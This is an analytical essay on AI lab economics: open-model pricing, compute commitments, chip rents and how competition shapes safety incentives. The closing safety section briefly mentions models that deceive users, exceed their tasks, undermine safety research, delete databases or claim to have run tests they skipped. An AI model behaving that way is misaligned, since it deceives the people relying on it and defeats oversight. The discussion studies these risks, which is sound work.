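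Open models cost less per completed task, though in some comparisons the gap is smaller than their list prices suggest. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro* reports that the model costs an average of $2.11 per task on its Intelligence Index, a set of ten tests that cover much more than coding. 송's *키미 K3.1 프로* (2026), on the Korean news site Wikitree, reports that Opus 5.5 costs 2.8 times as much on the same index, or about $5.90. On Amazon's test, Ergo cost $1.41 per task and Kimi $1.58. Since Ergo's tokens cost at most half as much as Kimi's, Ergo must have used many more tokens, unless Amazon bought Kimi from a cheaper host.

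### When the expensive model is worth it

A model that fails more often can cost more overall, because someone has to find the failure and put it right. Suppose the expensive model costs $1 per task and solves 85%, and the cheap one costs $0.10 and solves 65%, roughly the success rates of Opus 5.5 and Ergo on Amazon's test. If H is the cost of a failed task, the average task costs:

cheap model = 0.10 + 0.35H

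expensive model = 1 + 0.15H

The two are equal when 0.20H = 0.90, so the expensive model is worth buying if a failure costs more than $4.50. In general:

break-even cost of a failure = difference in cost per task ÷ difference in success rate

A programmer paid $1,000 for an eight-hour day costs about $2 a minute, so avoiding a failure that takes more than two minutes to deal with would justify the expensive model.

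Actual coding tasks cost more than this. The Rundown AI's *Amazon’s Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026) reports that Ergo did Amazon's coding test at a tenth of Opus 5.5's cost, which would put Opus at about $14 per task. That may be too high, because it would make Opus nine times as expensive as Kimi on this test, compared with 2.8 times on the Intelligence Index. The table shows both possibilities, and what happens if the gap in success rates shrinks.

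| Cheap model, per task | Expensive model, per task | Gap in success rate | Expensive model pays if a failure costs more than | In programmer's time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $0.10 | $1.00 | 20 points | $4.50 | 2 minutes |
| $1.41 | $4.42 (2.8 times Kimi's cost) | 20 points | $15 | 7 minutes |
| $1.41 | $14.10 (ten times Ergo's cost) | 20 points | $63 | 30 minutes |
| $1.41 | $14.10 | 5 points | $254 | 2 hours |

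The cheap model suits work where a failure does little harm, such as prototypes, small scripts, documentation and first drafts of tests. It also suits many similar changes, such as moving 500 files to a new version of a library, if the old tests still apply. The expensive model is the better choice for code that handles payments or passwords, for changes to a live database, and for bugs that only a senior engineer would spot in review.

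The case for the expensive model is also stronger on long tasks. On a set of very long tasks in Amazon's results, Ergo solved 20.5%, Opus 5.5 60.1% and Fable 5.2 72.6%. When the gap in success rates is 40 points instead of 20, a failure needs to cost only half as much to justify the same difference in price. Failures are also likely to cost more when an agent has spent hours going in the wrong direction.

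Code that passes the same tests can still differ in quality. Amazon also graded the quality of the models' code, and gave Ergo 32 points, Opus 5.5 50 and Fable 5.2 52. Poor code that works now can take longer to change later, and few buyers will count that extra time when they compare models.

### Using both

If tests catch failures automatically, a firm can use both models, giving every task to the cheap one first and passing only the failures to the expensive one. At the same prices of $0.10 and $1 per task, the cheap model attempts 100 tasks for $10 and solves 65. The expensive model then attempts the other 35 for $35. If it can solve everything the cheap model can, it solves 20 of them. The firm pays $45 instead of $100 and has the same 15 failures as if it had used the expensive model for everything.

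The lab in this example loses 65% of its sales, but it keeps the tasks for which customers would pay most. If a failure costs the firm $50, the 20 extra successes are worth $1,000 to it, or about $29 for each of the 35 attempts. The lab could charge close to that unless other labs had equally good models. This may help explain why the labs raised the list prices of their best models over the past year while they cut the prices of their small ones.

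Cursor, which sells a code editor and its own Composer models, estimated that building a web browser from scratch would cost a little over $10,000 with GPT-5.5 alone, according to *maxxing puts OpenAI and Anthropic IPOs at risk* (2026), an article on ChinaTechNews.com. Splitting the work between Composer and Claude Opus 4.8 brought the cost down to $1,339. Cursor benefits when customers use Composer, and the example doesn't show whether the two browsers were equally good. Anthropic still got part of the work, which fits the article's view that firms still use American labs for the parts of a job that justify the price.

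### The evidence of adoption

The most detailed evidence that large American firms use Chinese open models comes from an investigation by the Republican chairmen of two US House committees, who obtained documents and briefings from three companies. Their report, which the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published on 20 November, concludes that firms choose these models because they are cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as the best American ones.

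Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). One version handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day. The food delivery company DoorDash has deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost at least $5,000 to run. Anysphere, which makes Cursor, built its flagship Composer 2 on a model from Moonshot, but the model's origin became public only after an independent developer worked it out.

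The three companies show that open models can do real work on a large scale, but they are weak evidence about coding in general. Airbnb's main uses are in customer support. DoorDash's $5,000 threshold is low, so the 25 families together may have cost as little as $125,000. The chairmen also chose the companies to help show that Chinese models are a threat. Cursor is the important case for the labs because it used to mainly resell their models and can now offer programmers its own product instead.

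Airbnb and DoorDash told the committees that they had paid nothing to any Chinese developer. The money spent on using open models goes to cloud companies and hosts, so spending data such as Ramp's can miss most of that use. Chinese models made up 41% of downloads on the leading site for open models over the past year, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), but downloads don't show how much a model is used, since one download can be a student's experiment or serve millions of customers.

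Traffic at the hosts is a better guide. SemiAnalysis reports that Fireworks, one of the larger hosts, serves over 40 trillion tokens a day. That would be enough for about three million average *TraceLab* sessions, although much of the traffic is probably not coding. The average cost per token has also fallen among customers of the routing service Vercel, which may partly reflect a move to cheaper models, although the labs' own price cuts lowered it too.

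Open models have taken a large volume of work but not yet a comparable share of the revenue. At Ergo's price, a host would need almost six average sessions to earn what Anthropic gets for one on Opus 5.5. The hosts' revenue understates the labs' lost revenue, because some of those sessions would otherwise have gone to a lab at the lab's price.

### What the labs can offer instead

The labs' best defence is to keep improving their models. In October, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55 on the Intelligence Index, ahead of Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra and three points behind Opus 5.5. By early December it trailed the top closed models by 11 or 12 points, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). Interconnects, a newsletter about open models, argues that each new closed model also makes new kinds of work possible, so open models are always catching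 up.

This protects the labs only on work that the open models can't do yet. A firm whose agents mostly fix small bugs gains little from a model that can work alone for a day. Three months is also a short time to earn back the cost of training. In Amodei's more generous example, a model needed four months of full sales to break even. Once an open model catches up, it limits what the lab can charge, even though the lab doesn't lose all its customers at once.

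Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed labs could train their models continuously on feedback from users, which may widen the gap with open models. Moonshot can do this with its own apps, but it doesn't see how people use Kimi when someone else hosts it. Interconnects still expects open models to gain ground in repetitive work, where being good enough at one task matters more than general ability.

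Labs also sell support and integration, which PitchBook's Rolfes expects to keep large customers loyal. That argument was stronger when the alternative was to download a model and run it without a supplier's help. A firm that already rents computers from Amazon can now get Ergo there too, on the same bill and with the same support team.

The labs have a good security case against some open models, but not against open weights in general. Bot Mutiny notes that the House report cites research in which some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a request mentioned politically sensitive topics. A bank might reasonably refuse to use such a model for its software. But a firm that runs open weights on its own machines doesn't have to send its code to anyone, whereas Anthropic requires customers' data to be stored for 30 days for its Fable models. Buyers worried about China can choose Ergo or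 France's Mistral Large 4, though they perform somewhat worse.

The labs' argument that cheap models waste tokens has weakened. In July it was true of Kimi K3, which cost more to run than Claude Opus 4.8 on a test of office work and took almost an hour per task, according to Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026). K3.1 Pro still produced 150 million output tokens on the Intelligence Index, against a median of 87 million for comparable models, but it costs much less per task than Opus 5.5 even with those tokens counted. Speed still matters if a programmer is waiting, and on Amazon's coding test Kimi took 22 minutes per task while Ergo took 14.

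A lab can also compete on price by offering a smaller model. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, for example, is much cheaper per token than Ergo at any host. This keeps customers, but the lab has to accept the low price set by competition from open models.

### Whether new models would stay free

The low prices of open models depend on someone else paying to train them. The House report says that leading Chinese developers are making heavy losses, which state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing help them sustain. It also cites federal investigations that accuse them of copying capabilities from American models. In July, DeepSeek charged about 87 cents per million output tokens for V4-Pro, a quarter of the $3.48 that the LessWrong essay on AI profits had found at independent hosts. Either DeepSeek ran its model far more efficiently than the hosts did, or it was charging less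 than the model cost to run.

Some makers appear to want more money. New licences require certain large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, which the House report calls the start of a "monetization phase". The report compares the strategy with that of Huawei, whose cheap telecoms equipment was expensive to remove. The Chinese government has also reportedly considered limiting foreign access to the country's most advanced models.

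In terms of the two-period model, the makers would be giving the product away in the first year and charging for it in the second. Charging later is harder with open weights than with an API, because a firm that has downloaded a model can keep using it on the old terms. Airbnb, for example, could run its version of Qwen for years. The maker can charge only for new models, and no more than their added value over the old ones and over the models other makers still give away.

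Lock-in to an open model gives its maker little power. DoorDash said that it could replace most of its other Chinese models almost immediately, but that replacing one it had built into a larger system could take six months. Even during those six months, the maker can't raise the price of the model DoorDash already has. The maker could stop improving the model, which would matter more in coding than in summarising phone calls, because programmers notice when a model doesn't know the latest version of a library.

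Competition among the makers also makes it hard for any one of them to start charging. If Moonshot kept its next model closed, Alibaba or Z.ai could publish one and win over its developers. The makers would all have to stop publishing open models at about the same time. That is most likely to happen if the Chinese government told them to stop or if their funding ran out together. Amazon would still have a reason to publish Ergo's successors, because it earns money from the machines that run them. But Ergo was three months behind Kimi in December, so closed labs would have about twice as long as they do now before a free model caught up.

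If all makers of open models stopped releasing new ones, the effect on prices would be gradual. Hosts would still sell the existing models for little more than they cost to run, and that cost would keep falling as chips improved. The labs could not charge much more for the routine coding that those models already do well. They could charge more for everything else, because each new closed model would keep its lead until another lab matched it.

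## Whether the labs can carry their fixed costs

Open-weight models limit what the labs can charge, but the labs' largest bills don't fall when their prices do. These bills come from compute commitments, which are contracts to pay for computing capacity over several years. Many are take-or-pay, meaning the lab pays whether or not it uses the capacity. Whether a lab would gain from raising its prices to cover these bills depends on how much spare capacity it has.

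### Anthropic's compute commitments

Tully counts seven contracts worth $630 billion in Anthropic's October filing. Of that, 70%, or about $441 billion, is non-cancellable. By 10 November, Anthropic's purchase and lease commitments came to $900.9 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). That is about 65 times what its customers had committed to spend with it.

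Published totals for Anthropic's commitments differ because the company kept signing contracts and each source counts different ones. Dina (2026), in *'We must pay Google the difference'*, gives the lowest total, from a September draft of the filing. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, Herrera and Kahn, and Parekh each give a different total for the October version. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026) explains the first November figure.

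| Total | Source | Filing | What it covers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $518 billion | Dina | September draft | Six partners over about ten years |
| $542–567 billion | Forlini | October | $417 billion of contracts starting in 2026 or 2027, plus an estimated $125–150 billion for more capacity from 2028 to 2031 |
| $630 billion | Tully | October | Seven service contracts and equipment leases |
| Up to $750 billion | Kahn | October | At least $475 billion of cloud purchases, plus chip leases |
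| About $800 billion | Parekh | October | Commitments to all the compute partners that the filing names |
| $895.4 billion | Radar Digital | 2 November | All purchase commitments and leases with a fixed value |
| $900.9 billion | EconoTimes | 10 November | The same, updated |

About $214 billion of Anthropic's $895.4 billion November total is in contracts that include a right to terminate, or that start only if the supplier finds financing, sites and permits. That leaves about $682 billion in firm commitments. The total also excludes $150–175 billion for agreements without a fixed price, so everything Anthropic has signed could cost over $1 trillion.

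The three big cloud companies account for $276.2 billion of this, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026). Anthropic must spend at least $121.3 billion with Google by July 2033 and $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036, and pay the difference if it uses less. Its $44.9 billion contract with Microsoft is a little looser because Anthropic can cancel any block of capacity that Microsoft fails to deliver.

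### How much revenue the payments require

Anthropic must pay $70.7 billion in the 12 months after September 2026 and expects its payments to total $451.6 billion by the end of 2030. Nearly all the rest falls between 2031 and 2045. In the first nine months of 2026, Anthropic earned $1.77 in revenue for each dollar it spent on compute. The table shows the yearly revenue it would need to keep that ratio, and the revenue it would need for a ratio of $1.18, which is one third lower. The ratio would fall that far if, for example, prices dropped by a third and customers used no more tokens.

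| Period | Payments ($ billion) | Average per year | Yearly revenue at $1.77 | Yearly revenue at $1.18 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| October 2026 to September 2027 | 70.7 | 71 | 125 | 83 |
| October 2027 to December 2030 | 380.9 | 117 | 207 | 138 |
| 2031 to 2045 | 449.3 | 30 | 53 | 35 |

Anthropic's run rate was about $81 billion at the end of October. It would have to grow by roughly 45% a year to reach $207 billion by the middle of the second period, or 23% a year to reach $138 billion. Revenue rose 47% in the third quarter alone, so neither rate looks impossible, although Anthropic expects its growth to slow.

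At the lower ratio, $1.18 of revenue per dollar of compute, Anthropic could pay for its compute but not all of its other costs. Salaries, sales and other costs, excluding employee shares and donations, came to about 55 cents per dollar of compute in those nine months, so Anthropic needs about $1.55 of revenue per dollar of compute to break even. If those other costs grew in line with compute, it would lose about $26 billion in the first year at the lower ratio.

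Anthropic could afford that for some time. It had $131.9 billion of cash and short-term investments at the end of September, and its listing and the private share sale brought in almost $118 billion more. If revenue stopped growing at $81 billion and other costs stayed at their third-quarter level, about $18 billion a year, Anthropic would lose about $8 billion in the first year and $55 billion a year after that, or $186 billion by the end of 2030. The contracts without a fixed price could use up the rest of its cash. So the contracts could eventually ruin a lab that stops growing, but they don't force Anthropic to raise prices in 2027.

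The *Financial Times* gave a much higher estimate, that Anthropic needs about $602 billion of revenue a year. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Set $602 Billion Revenue Test* (2026) sets out the calculation. It treats the commitments as $1 trillion of invested capital that should earn 20% a year after tax, or $200 billion. At a 17% tax rate and a 40% operating margin, earning that much requires $602 billion of revenue. But the calculation treats the commitments as money invested at the start, when they are mostly rent that Anthropic will pay over 19 years, so the result is little help in judging whether Anthropic can pay its bills.

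These calculations cover only contracts Anthropic has already signed, and it will sign more if demand keeps growing. Amodei said in December 2025 that Anthropic plans for growth near the 10th percentile of its forecasts, meaning growth it expects to exceed about nine times in ten. Outsiders can't check this, because Anthropic hasn't published the forecasts.

### OpenAI's cash and advertising

OpenAI depends much more on new money. It expects to burn $45 billion in cash in 2026, about 80% more than it had forecast, and another $40 billion in 2027 (The Information, 2026, *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year*). The 2027 forecast depends on revenue tripling from $35 billion to about $105 billion (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says 'enterprise run rate doubled'*). If revenue were a third lower and spending stayed the same, OpenAI would burn $75 billion in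 2027.

OpenAI's forecasts have not been reliable. In October it reported a run rate of about $50 billion, $20 billion less than it had told investors a month earlier, according to *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026). A July presentation estimated that the company would use $278 billion in cash from 2026 to 2030, and the estimate for 2026 has since gone up.

Parekh put OpenAI's compute commitments at $750 billion in September, when the figure for Anthropic was $517 billion. OpenAI has not published a payment schedule like Anthropic's, so outsiders can't repeat the calculation above for it. It is trying to raise $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion and has given investors more time to decide. The $20 billion would cover about six months of the cash burn it expects in 2027. OpenAI has no credit rating from the major agencies, which makes borrowing expensive. It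 also plans to list its shares, but two investors told the *Financial Times* that it might have to accept a valuation below $1.25 trillion.

Advertising lets a lab earn more without charging users. OpenAI began showing ads in ChatGPT in February 2026, although Altman had once described them as a last resort. By August they were generating revenue at an annual rate of $1 billion, or about $1 per weekly user. That revenue would have to grow 40-fold to cover OpenAI's expected cash burn in 2027. But even modest ad revenue gives OpenAI a reason to keep ChatGPT free for most people, since a higher price would shrink the audience.

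### Why a large bill doesn't set the price

Suppose a lab has rented enough chips to handle 100 million tasks a month. The rent is the same however many tasks it handles, so an extra task costs it almost nothing until the chips are full. The table shows the lab's monthly revenue at four prices, first with ordinary demand and then when customers want twice as many tasks at every price.

| Price per task | Tasks wanted | Revenue | Tasks wanted, doubled demand | Revenue, doubled demand |
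| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $4 | 120 million | $400 million | 240 million | $400 million |
| $6 | 90 million | $540 million | 180 million | $600 million |
| $8 | 60 million | $480 million | 120 million | $800 million |
| $10 | 30 million | $300 million | 60 million | $600 million |

With ordinary demand, the best of these prices is $6. If the rent is $400 million a month, the lab makes $140 million at that price. If the rent is $600 million, it loses $60 million at $6 and $300 million at $10. The rent reduces profit by the same amount in every row, so it doesn't change which price is best.

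Whether a lab gains by cutting its price or raising it depends on whether it has spare chips. A lab that charges $8 a task when demand is ordinary leaves 40% of its capacity idle, and would gain $60 million a month by cutting its price to $6. If demand doubles, a lab that charges $6 has to turn away 80 million tasks a month, and would gain $200 million a month by raising its price to $8. It could also stay at $6 and ration capacity, as labs do when they tighten usage limits. Rationing earns less now but may annoy customers less than a price rise.

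A lab with rivals has even more reason to cut prices when it has spare capacity, because it can also win their customers. It can reduce this pressure somewhat by moving chips between training and serving customers as demand changes. Herrera and Kahn report that serving tokens cost Anthropic $2.4 billion in the first half of 2026, about a quarter of its compute bill, and most of the rest presumably went on research and training. But chips used for training don't bring in money until the new model goes on sale.

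Lock-in raises the most that customers will pay, but a lab would want to charge that price whether its rent is high or low.

### Scarce or idle chips in late 2026

Anthropic was short of chips for much of 2026. It had not expected so much demand for Claude Code and its office agent, Cowork, and had to rush to find more computing capacity, according to The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months*. In the third quarter, Anthropic was still renting chips at short notice and high prices.

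By late November, chip rents were falling. *SpaceX被曝下调Blackwell GPU租金最高约35% 并低价转租Anthropic退还的H200芯片* (SpaceX资讯, 2026) gives figures from Ornn, which tracks the prices customers actually pay. The B200 and B300 are from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which is newer than the H200.

| Nvidia chip | Peak | Rent per hour in late November | Fall since the peak |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| H200 | 11 November | $6.53 | 16% |
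| B200 | 8 November | $9.07 | 8.8% |
| B300 | Mid-October | $10.87 | 24% |

Rents under multi-year contracts fell faster, by 30% to 40% within weeks for some of Nvidia's most advanced chips, according to 财联社's *英伟达芯片租赁价据悉暴跌高达40%，“大空头”伯里：恐怕还要跌* (2026). This was partly because a new American export order left more chips on the domestic market. Expensive financing and delays in building data centres also reduced demand. Some AI developers now have more capacity than they can use. A broker told The Information that one well-known start-up is reselling some of its capacity, according to Faisal's *Some AI Startups Rented Too Much GPU Power* (2026).

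The large labs' position is less clear. SpaceX cut the rent for small groups of Blackwell chips from about $15 an hour to between $10 and $12. But its chief executive, Elon Musk, says only groups of roughly 5,000 chips or fewer are getting cheaper, while some tightly connected clusters cost more, according to EconoTimes' *Musk Says SpaceX’s Average GPU Rental Price Rises* (2026). Labs need such clusters to train large models. Musk has chips to rent out, so his claim is not neutral evidence.

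SemiAnalysis reports that Anthropic will not renew its lease on about 50,000 H200 chips from SpaceX. Anthropic executives have told analysts that the company's agreement with SpaceX will end by mid-2027, but Musk says Anthropic wants much more capacity (IT之家, *马斯克再谈SpaceX算力对外租赁，嘲讽对手是“伪超大规模厂商”*, 2026). Anthropic may simply be replacing old, expensive chips with newer ones.

AI shares have also fallen. Anthropic was worth about $2.01 trillion when trading opened on 19 November and about $1.4 trillion by early December. The fall is weak evidence about spare capacity, because shares also fall when investors worry about interest rates or growth several years away.

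The shortage seems to be easing, but the largest labs show little sign yet of having many idle chips. That could change in 2027. Anthropic's committed payments for the year to September are about 80% higher than its annualized third-quarter compute bill. If demand doesn't grow by a similar amount, Anthropic will have spare capacity and a reason to cut prices.

Cheaper chips also help newcomers compete with labs that signed contracts at peak prices. If serving costs are 20% of the price of a token, a rival that pays 35% less for its chips saves 7% of the price. This advantage is small compared with the labs' current margins, but it would matter more in a price war.

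### Google's advantage

Google can wait longer than either lab for its AI business to pay off. In the two-period example, suppliers were willing to sell for $73 in the first year because next year's dollar was worth 90 cents to them. If one lab is so short of cash that next year's dollar is worth only 60 cents to it, it will charge no less than $82. Google can then win the customer at just under $82 and make about $9 over the two years, even though neither company's costs have changed. Financial pressure therefore makes a lab offer smaller introductory discounts, but the most it can charge later is still $130.

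Even Google is raising outside money for its AI expansion, and in June it announced plans to raise $80 billion, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026). It also rents chips from SpaceX for $920 million a month under a contract that runs until June 2029. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Open 34% Above IPO Price as Prospectus Details Infrastructure Commitments* (2026) reports a European Central Bank estimate that large technology companies had over $4 trillion of commitments that do not appear on their balance sheets. If investors stopped funding AI, Google would have to slow down too, though its other businesses would keep it going.

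Google also has reasons not to drive Anthropic out of business. It owns part of the company, and Anthropic's minimum payments to Google's cloud business average about $16.5 billion a year.

### If revenue falls short

A lab that can't cover its bills would probably look for new capital first. To raise $50 billion, Anthropic would have had to sell about 2.5% of the company at its opening valuation, but 3.6% at its valuation in early December. Suppliers can also lend money. Broadcom, which supplies Google's AI chips to Anthropic, has agreed to notes of up to $42 billion that pay the chip rent. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the interest compounds, so $1 billion of rent would grow to a debt of $1.54 billion if Anthropic paid nothing for five years. Google can make $30 billion of its funding depend on revenue targets, so that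 money might not be available when Anthropic needed it most.

New capital lets a lab keep its prices low for longer. OpenAI may find it harder than Anthropic to raise capital, so it may have to cut spending sooner.

A lab can also try to leave or renegotiate its contracts. Anthropic is due to pay SpaceX $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is available, but after early 2027 it can leave on 90 days' notice. Leaving would save up to $37 billion a year, although it is unclear how much of this is in the $70.7 billion due by September. Other suppliers may accept lower or later payments because Anthropic's failure would hurt them too. Amazon's contract with Anthropic makes up about 19% of its cloud business's backlog of orders. Broadcom has guaranteed $29 billion of debt owed by a company that leases chips to Anthropic, according to *Anthropic, Adding It Up* by capefearadvisors.

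Subletting unused capacity recovers only part of the cost, and it works badly if several labs need to do it at once. A lab that pays $10 an hour for a chip and sublets it for $6.50 loses $3.50 an hour instead of $10. But the tenant may host open-weight models, and the cheaper chips would help it undercut the lab. The same could happen if a lab went bankrupt, since the next user of its chips might get them at a much lower price.

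A merger is the outcome most likely to raise prices. A lab could join a company with other sources of income, as xAI did when it became part of SpaceX. That merger didn't reduce the number of competing labs, but one between OpenAI and Google, for example, would leave only two of the three largest sellers, and each would have less reason to offer discounts to the other's customers. Competition authorities would probably try to block such a deal unless one of the labs was about to fail.

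## What the business model does to incentives on safety

A merger between two of the three largest labs would give the remaining sellers less reason to cut prices or to hurry. Hurrying can make AI less safe because a lab needs time to test a model and fix the problems it finds. Users may want a model's help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. A model may also be badly aligned, meaning that it doesn't reliably do what its developers intend, and may deceive its users or go beyond the task they set.

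### What a month's delay costs

Suppose a lab that earns $5 billion a month has finished a new model, and its safety staff ask for another month of tests. A rival has just released a better model than the lab's current one. If customers can leave easily, a tenth of the lab's revenue might move to the rival for three months, so the delay would cost $1.5 billion. If switching costs keep nine out of ten of those customers from leaving, the delay would cost $150 million.

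Lock-in reduces the revenue a lab loses from existing customers when it delays a release for safety. But a new customer who signs with a rival during the delay will also find it hard to leave, so the lab may lose that business for years. Most of Anthropic's largest customers began spending heavily only in the past year, so much of the market is still choosing a supplier. While that lasts, lock-in may make a delay more expensive overall.

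### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) models how far competitors would cut their precautions to finish first. In the model, n teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI then works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

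A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the "enmity" between teams. If e is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

In the simplest version, nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. All the teams choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth s·e to it, so it gains ε·s·e/μ. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case its AI is now more dangerous, which costs it ε/n. The teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost:

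s = μ ÷ (e × n), or complete safety if that comes to more than 1

With five teams, an enmity of 1 and μ = 2, each team chooses a safety level of 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60%. If all five chose complete safety, each would still have a one-in-five chance of winning, and its expected payoff would be 2.5 times as high. But any team that expected the others to be careful would gain by cutting its own precautions.

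The table uses the formulas in the paper to show the chance of disaster when μ = 2.

| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Every team knows them all |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Risk usually rises with the number of teams and always rises with the enmity between them. It falls as capability matters more to winning, because teams then gain relatively little by skipping precautions. Surprisingly, teams that know more about each other usually take more risks. When every team knows every other team's capability, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by the enmity, so a leader with a small lead takes few precautions.

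These percentages follow from the model's assumptions and are not estimates of real danger. The model also assumes one race with one prize, whereas the labs release new AI models every few months and can recover from a slow quarter. Still, it helps show how the market affects incentives. When customers can leave easily, enmity is higher because a rival's success costs a lab more. Labs also publish test results at every launch, which puts them near the right-hand column.

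### Chips for safety research

Safety research uses chips that could otherwise serve customers. SemiAnalysis's estimates, discussed earlier, imply that a megawatt of capacity earns Anthropic about $108 million when it serves customers who pay by the token. Giving ten megawatts to safety research therefore costs the lab over $1 billion in revenue if such customers are waiting, but almost nothing if the chips would otherwise be idle. Spare capacity may appear in 2027, which would make safety research cheaper.

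Serving customers took only about a quarter of Anthropic's compute bill in the first half of 2026, so safety research competes for compute mainly with research on making the next model more capable. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) acknowledges that safety work can conflict with "immediate competitive and commercial priorities" and that other teams may have to give something up for it. Outsiders can't measure how often labs put other priorities ahead of safety, because the labs' accounts do not separate safety research from other research.

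The conflict over chips may be getting worse. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors its models increasingly carry out its research, including safety research. When models do the work, chips limit the pace of research more than staff do. Anthropic also warned that misaligned models could undermine the research they help with.

However, sales also pay for the chips needed to study the most capable models, which most need studying. A lab with little revenue could not afford that research.

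### What customers will put up with

Some safety measures annoy customers. A model that refuses dangerous requests will also refuse some harmless ones, and if the chatbot carries advertising, the lab loses income whenever a frustrated user closes the app. Storing customers' data helps a lab detect misuse spread over many conversations, but Anthropic's 30-day storage rule for its Fable models may have cost it business in the third quarter.

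Anthropic's dispute with the US government shows a much larger cost. According to Nolan, Anthropic refused to let its models be used for every lawful purpose, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump said he had directed all federal agencies to stop using its technology, and the Department of War later designated the company a supply-chain risk. A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but an appeals panel upheld the designation in September. Anthropic told investors that the dispute could lead other customers to delay purchases or demand extra contractual protection.

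Business customers also pay for some kinds of safety. A bank does not want a coding agent that deletes a database or claims to have run tests that it skipped. Such failures are partly alignment problems, so fixing them makes the product both better and safer. The bank gains almost nothing, however, when a model refuses to help a stranger make a weapon. A lab therefore earns much more from preventing harm to its customers than from preventing harm to everyone else.

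### What shareholders can demand of Anthropic

Anthropic's shareholders have little direct power over these choices. The company has several classes of share, which Anthropic describes in its filing.

| Class | Holder | Votes | Right to profits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | The public and other investors | One per share | Yes |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners | Almost none | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% on most matters | No |
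| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects a majority of the directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |

The trust's members have no financial interest in Anthropic. Public shareholders cannot replace the directors the trust elects, and they will lose any ordinary vote in which the founders oppose them. Shareholders also can't insist that profit come first, because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation. That status gives the directors wide discretion, so they may delay a model for safety's sake but don't have to.

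The founders therefore matter most. Mowshowitz expects them to run Anthropic indefinitely and notes that they and the employees can together overrule the trust. He also thinks the trust looks more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety.

Investors can still sell their shares, and a lower share price makes it more expensive for Anthropic to raise money and to pay its staff, who receive part of their income in shares. Suppliers also have influence through their contracts. Google can tie $30 billion of its funding to revenue targets, which Anthropic might miss after a long delay.

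### Anthropic drops its commitment to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, set out the safeguards that models would need at each level of capability. As GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains, the policy committed Anthropic to pausing development and deployment if a model was about to reach the next level and the company could not put adequate safeguards in place. Version 3.0 removed that commitment on 24 February 2026.

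Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons:

- Its tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, for example, but that did not prove they were dangerous.
- Governments had moved slowly and cared more about competitiveness than safety.
- A single company might find the highest safeguards impossible. The research institute RAND had judged that security against the most capable states' top-priority operations was "currently not possible".

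The policy document also says that if one developer paused while others went ahead, the least careful labs would set the pace, and the responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research. According to Firstpost, Anthropic attributed the change to "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation in a statement to Business Insider. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive told *TIME* unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

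Of Anthropic's stated reasons for dropping the pause, only the argument about competitors supports that decision. If the thresholds are unclear, that is a reason to write better ones, and a lab that can't build the safeguards should slow down, at least if the dangers are real. But a lab under commercial pressure would also make the argument about competitors, so the stated reasons don't show whether Anthropic was protecting its influence on safety or its sales. Anthropic may not distinguish sharply between the two, since its sales pay for its research.

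Anthropic's revenue rose from $4.7 billion in the first quarter to $11.6 billion in the second. A pause that kept revenue at the first quarter's level for another three months would have cost it $6.9 billion in revenue. But Anthropic said the situation it feared had not yet arisen, so it was not escaping a pause already under way. Its dispute with the government also became public that month, which suggests it would still accept a commercial loss for some principles.

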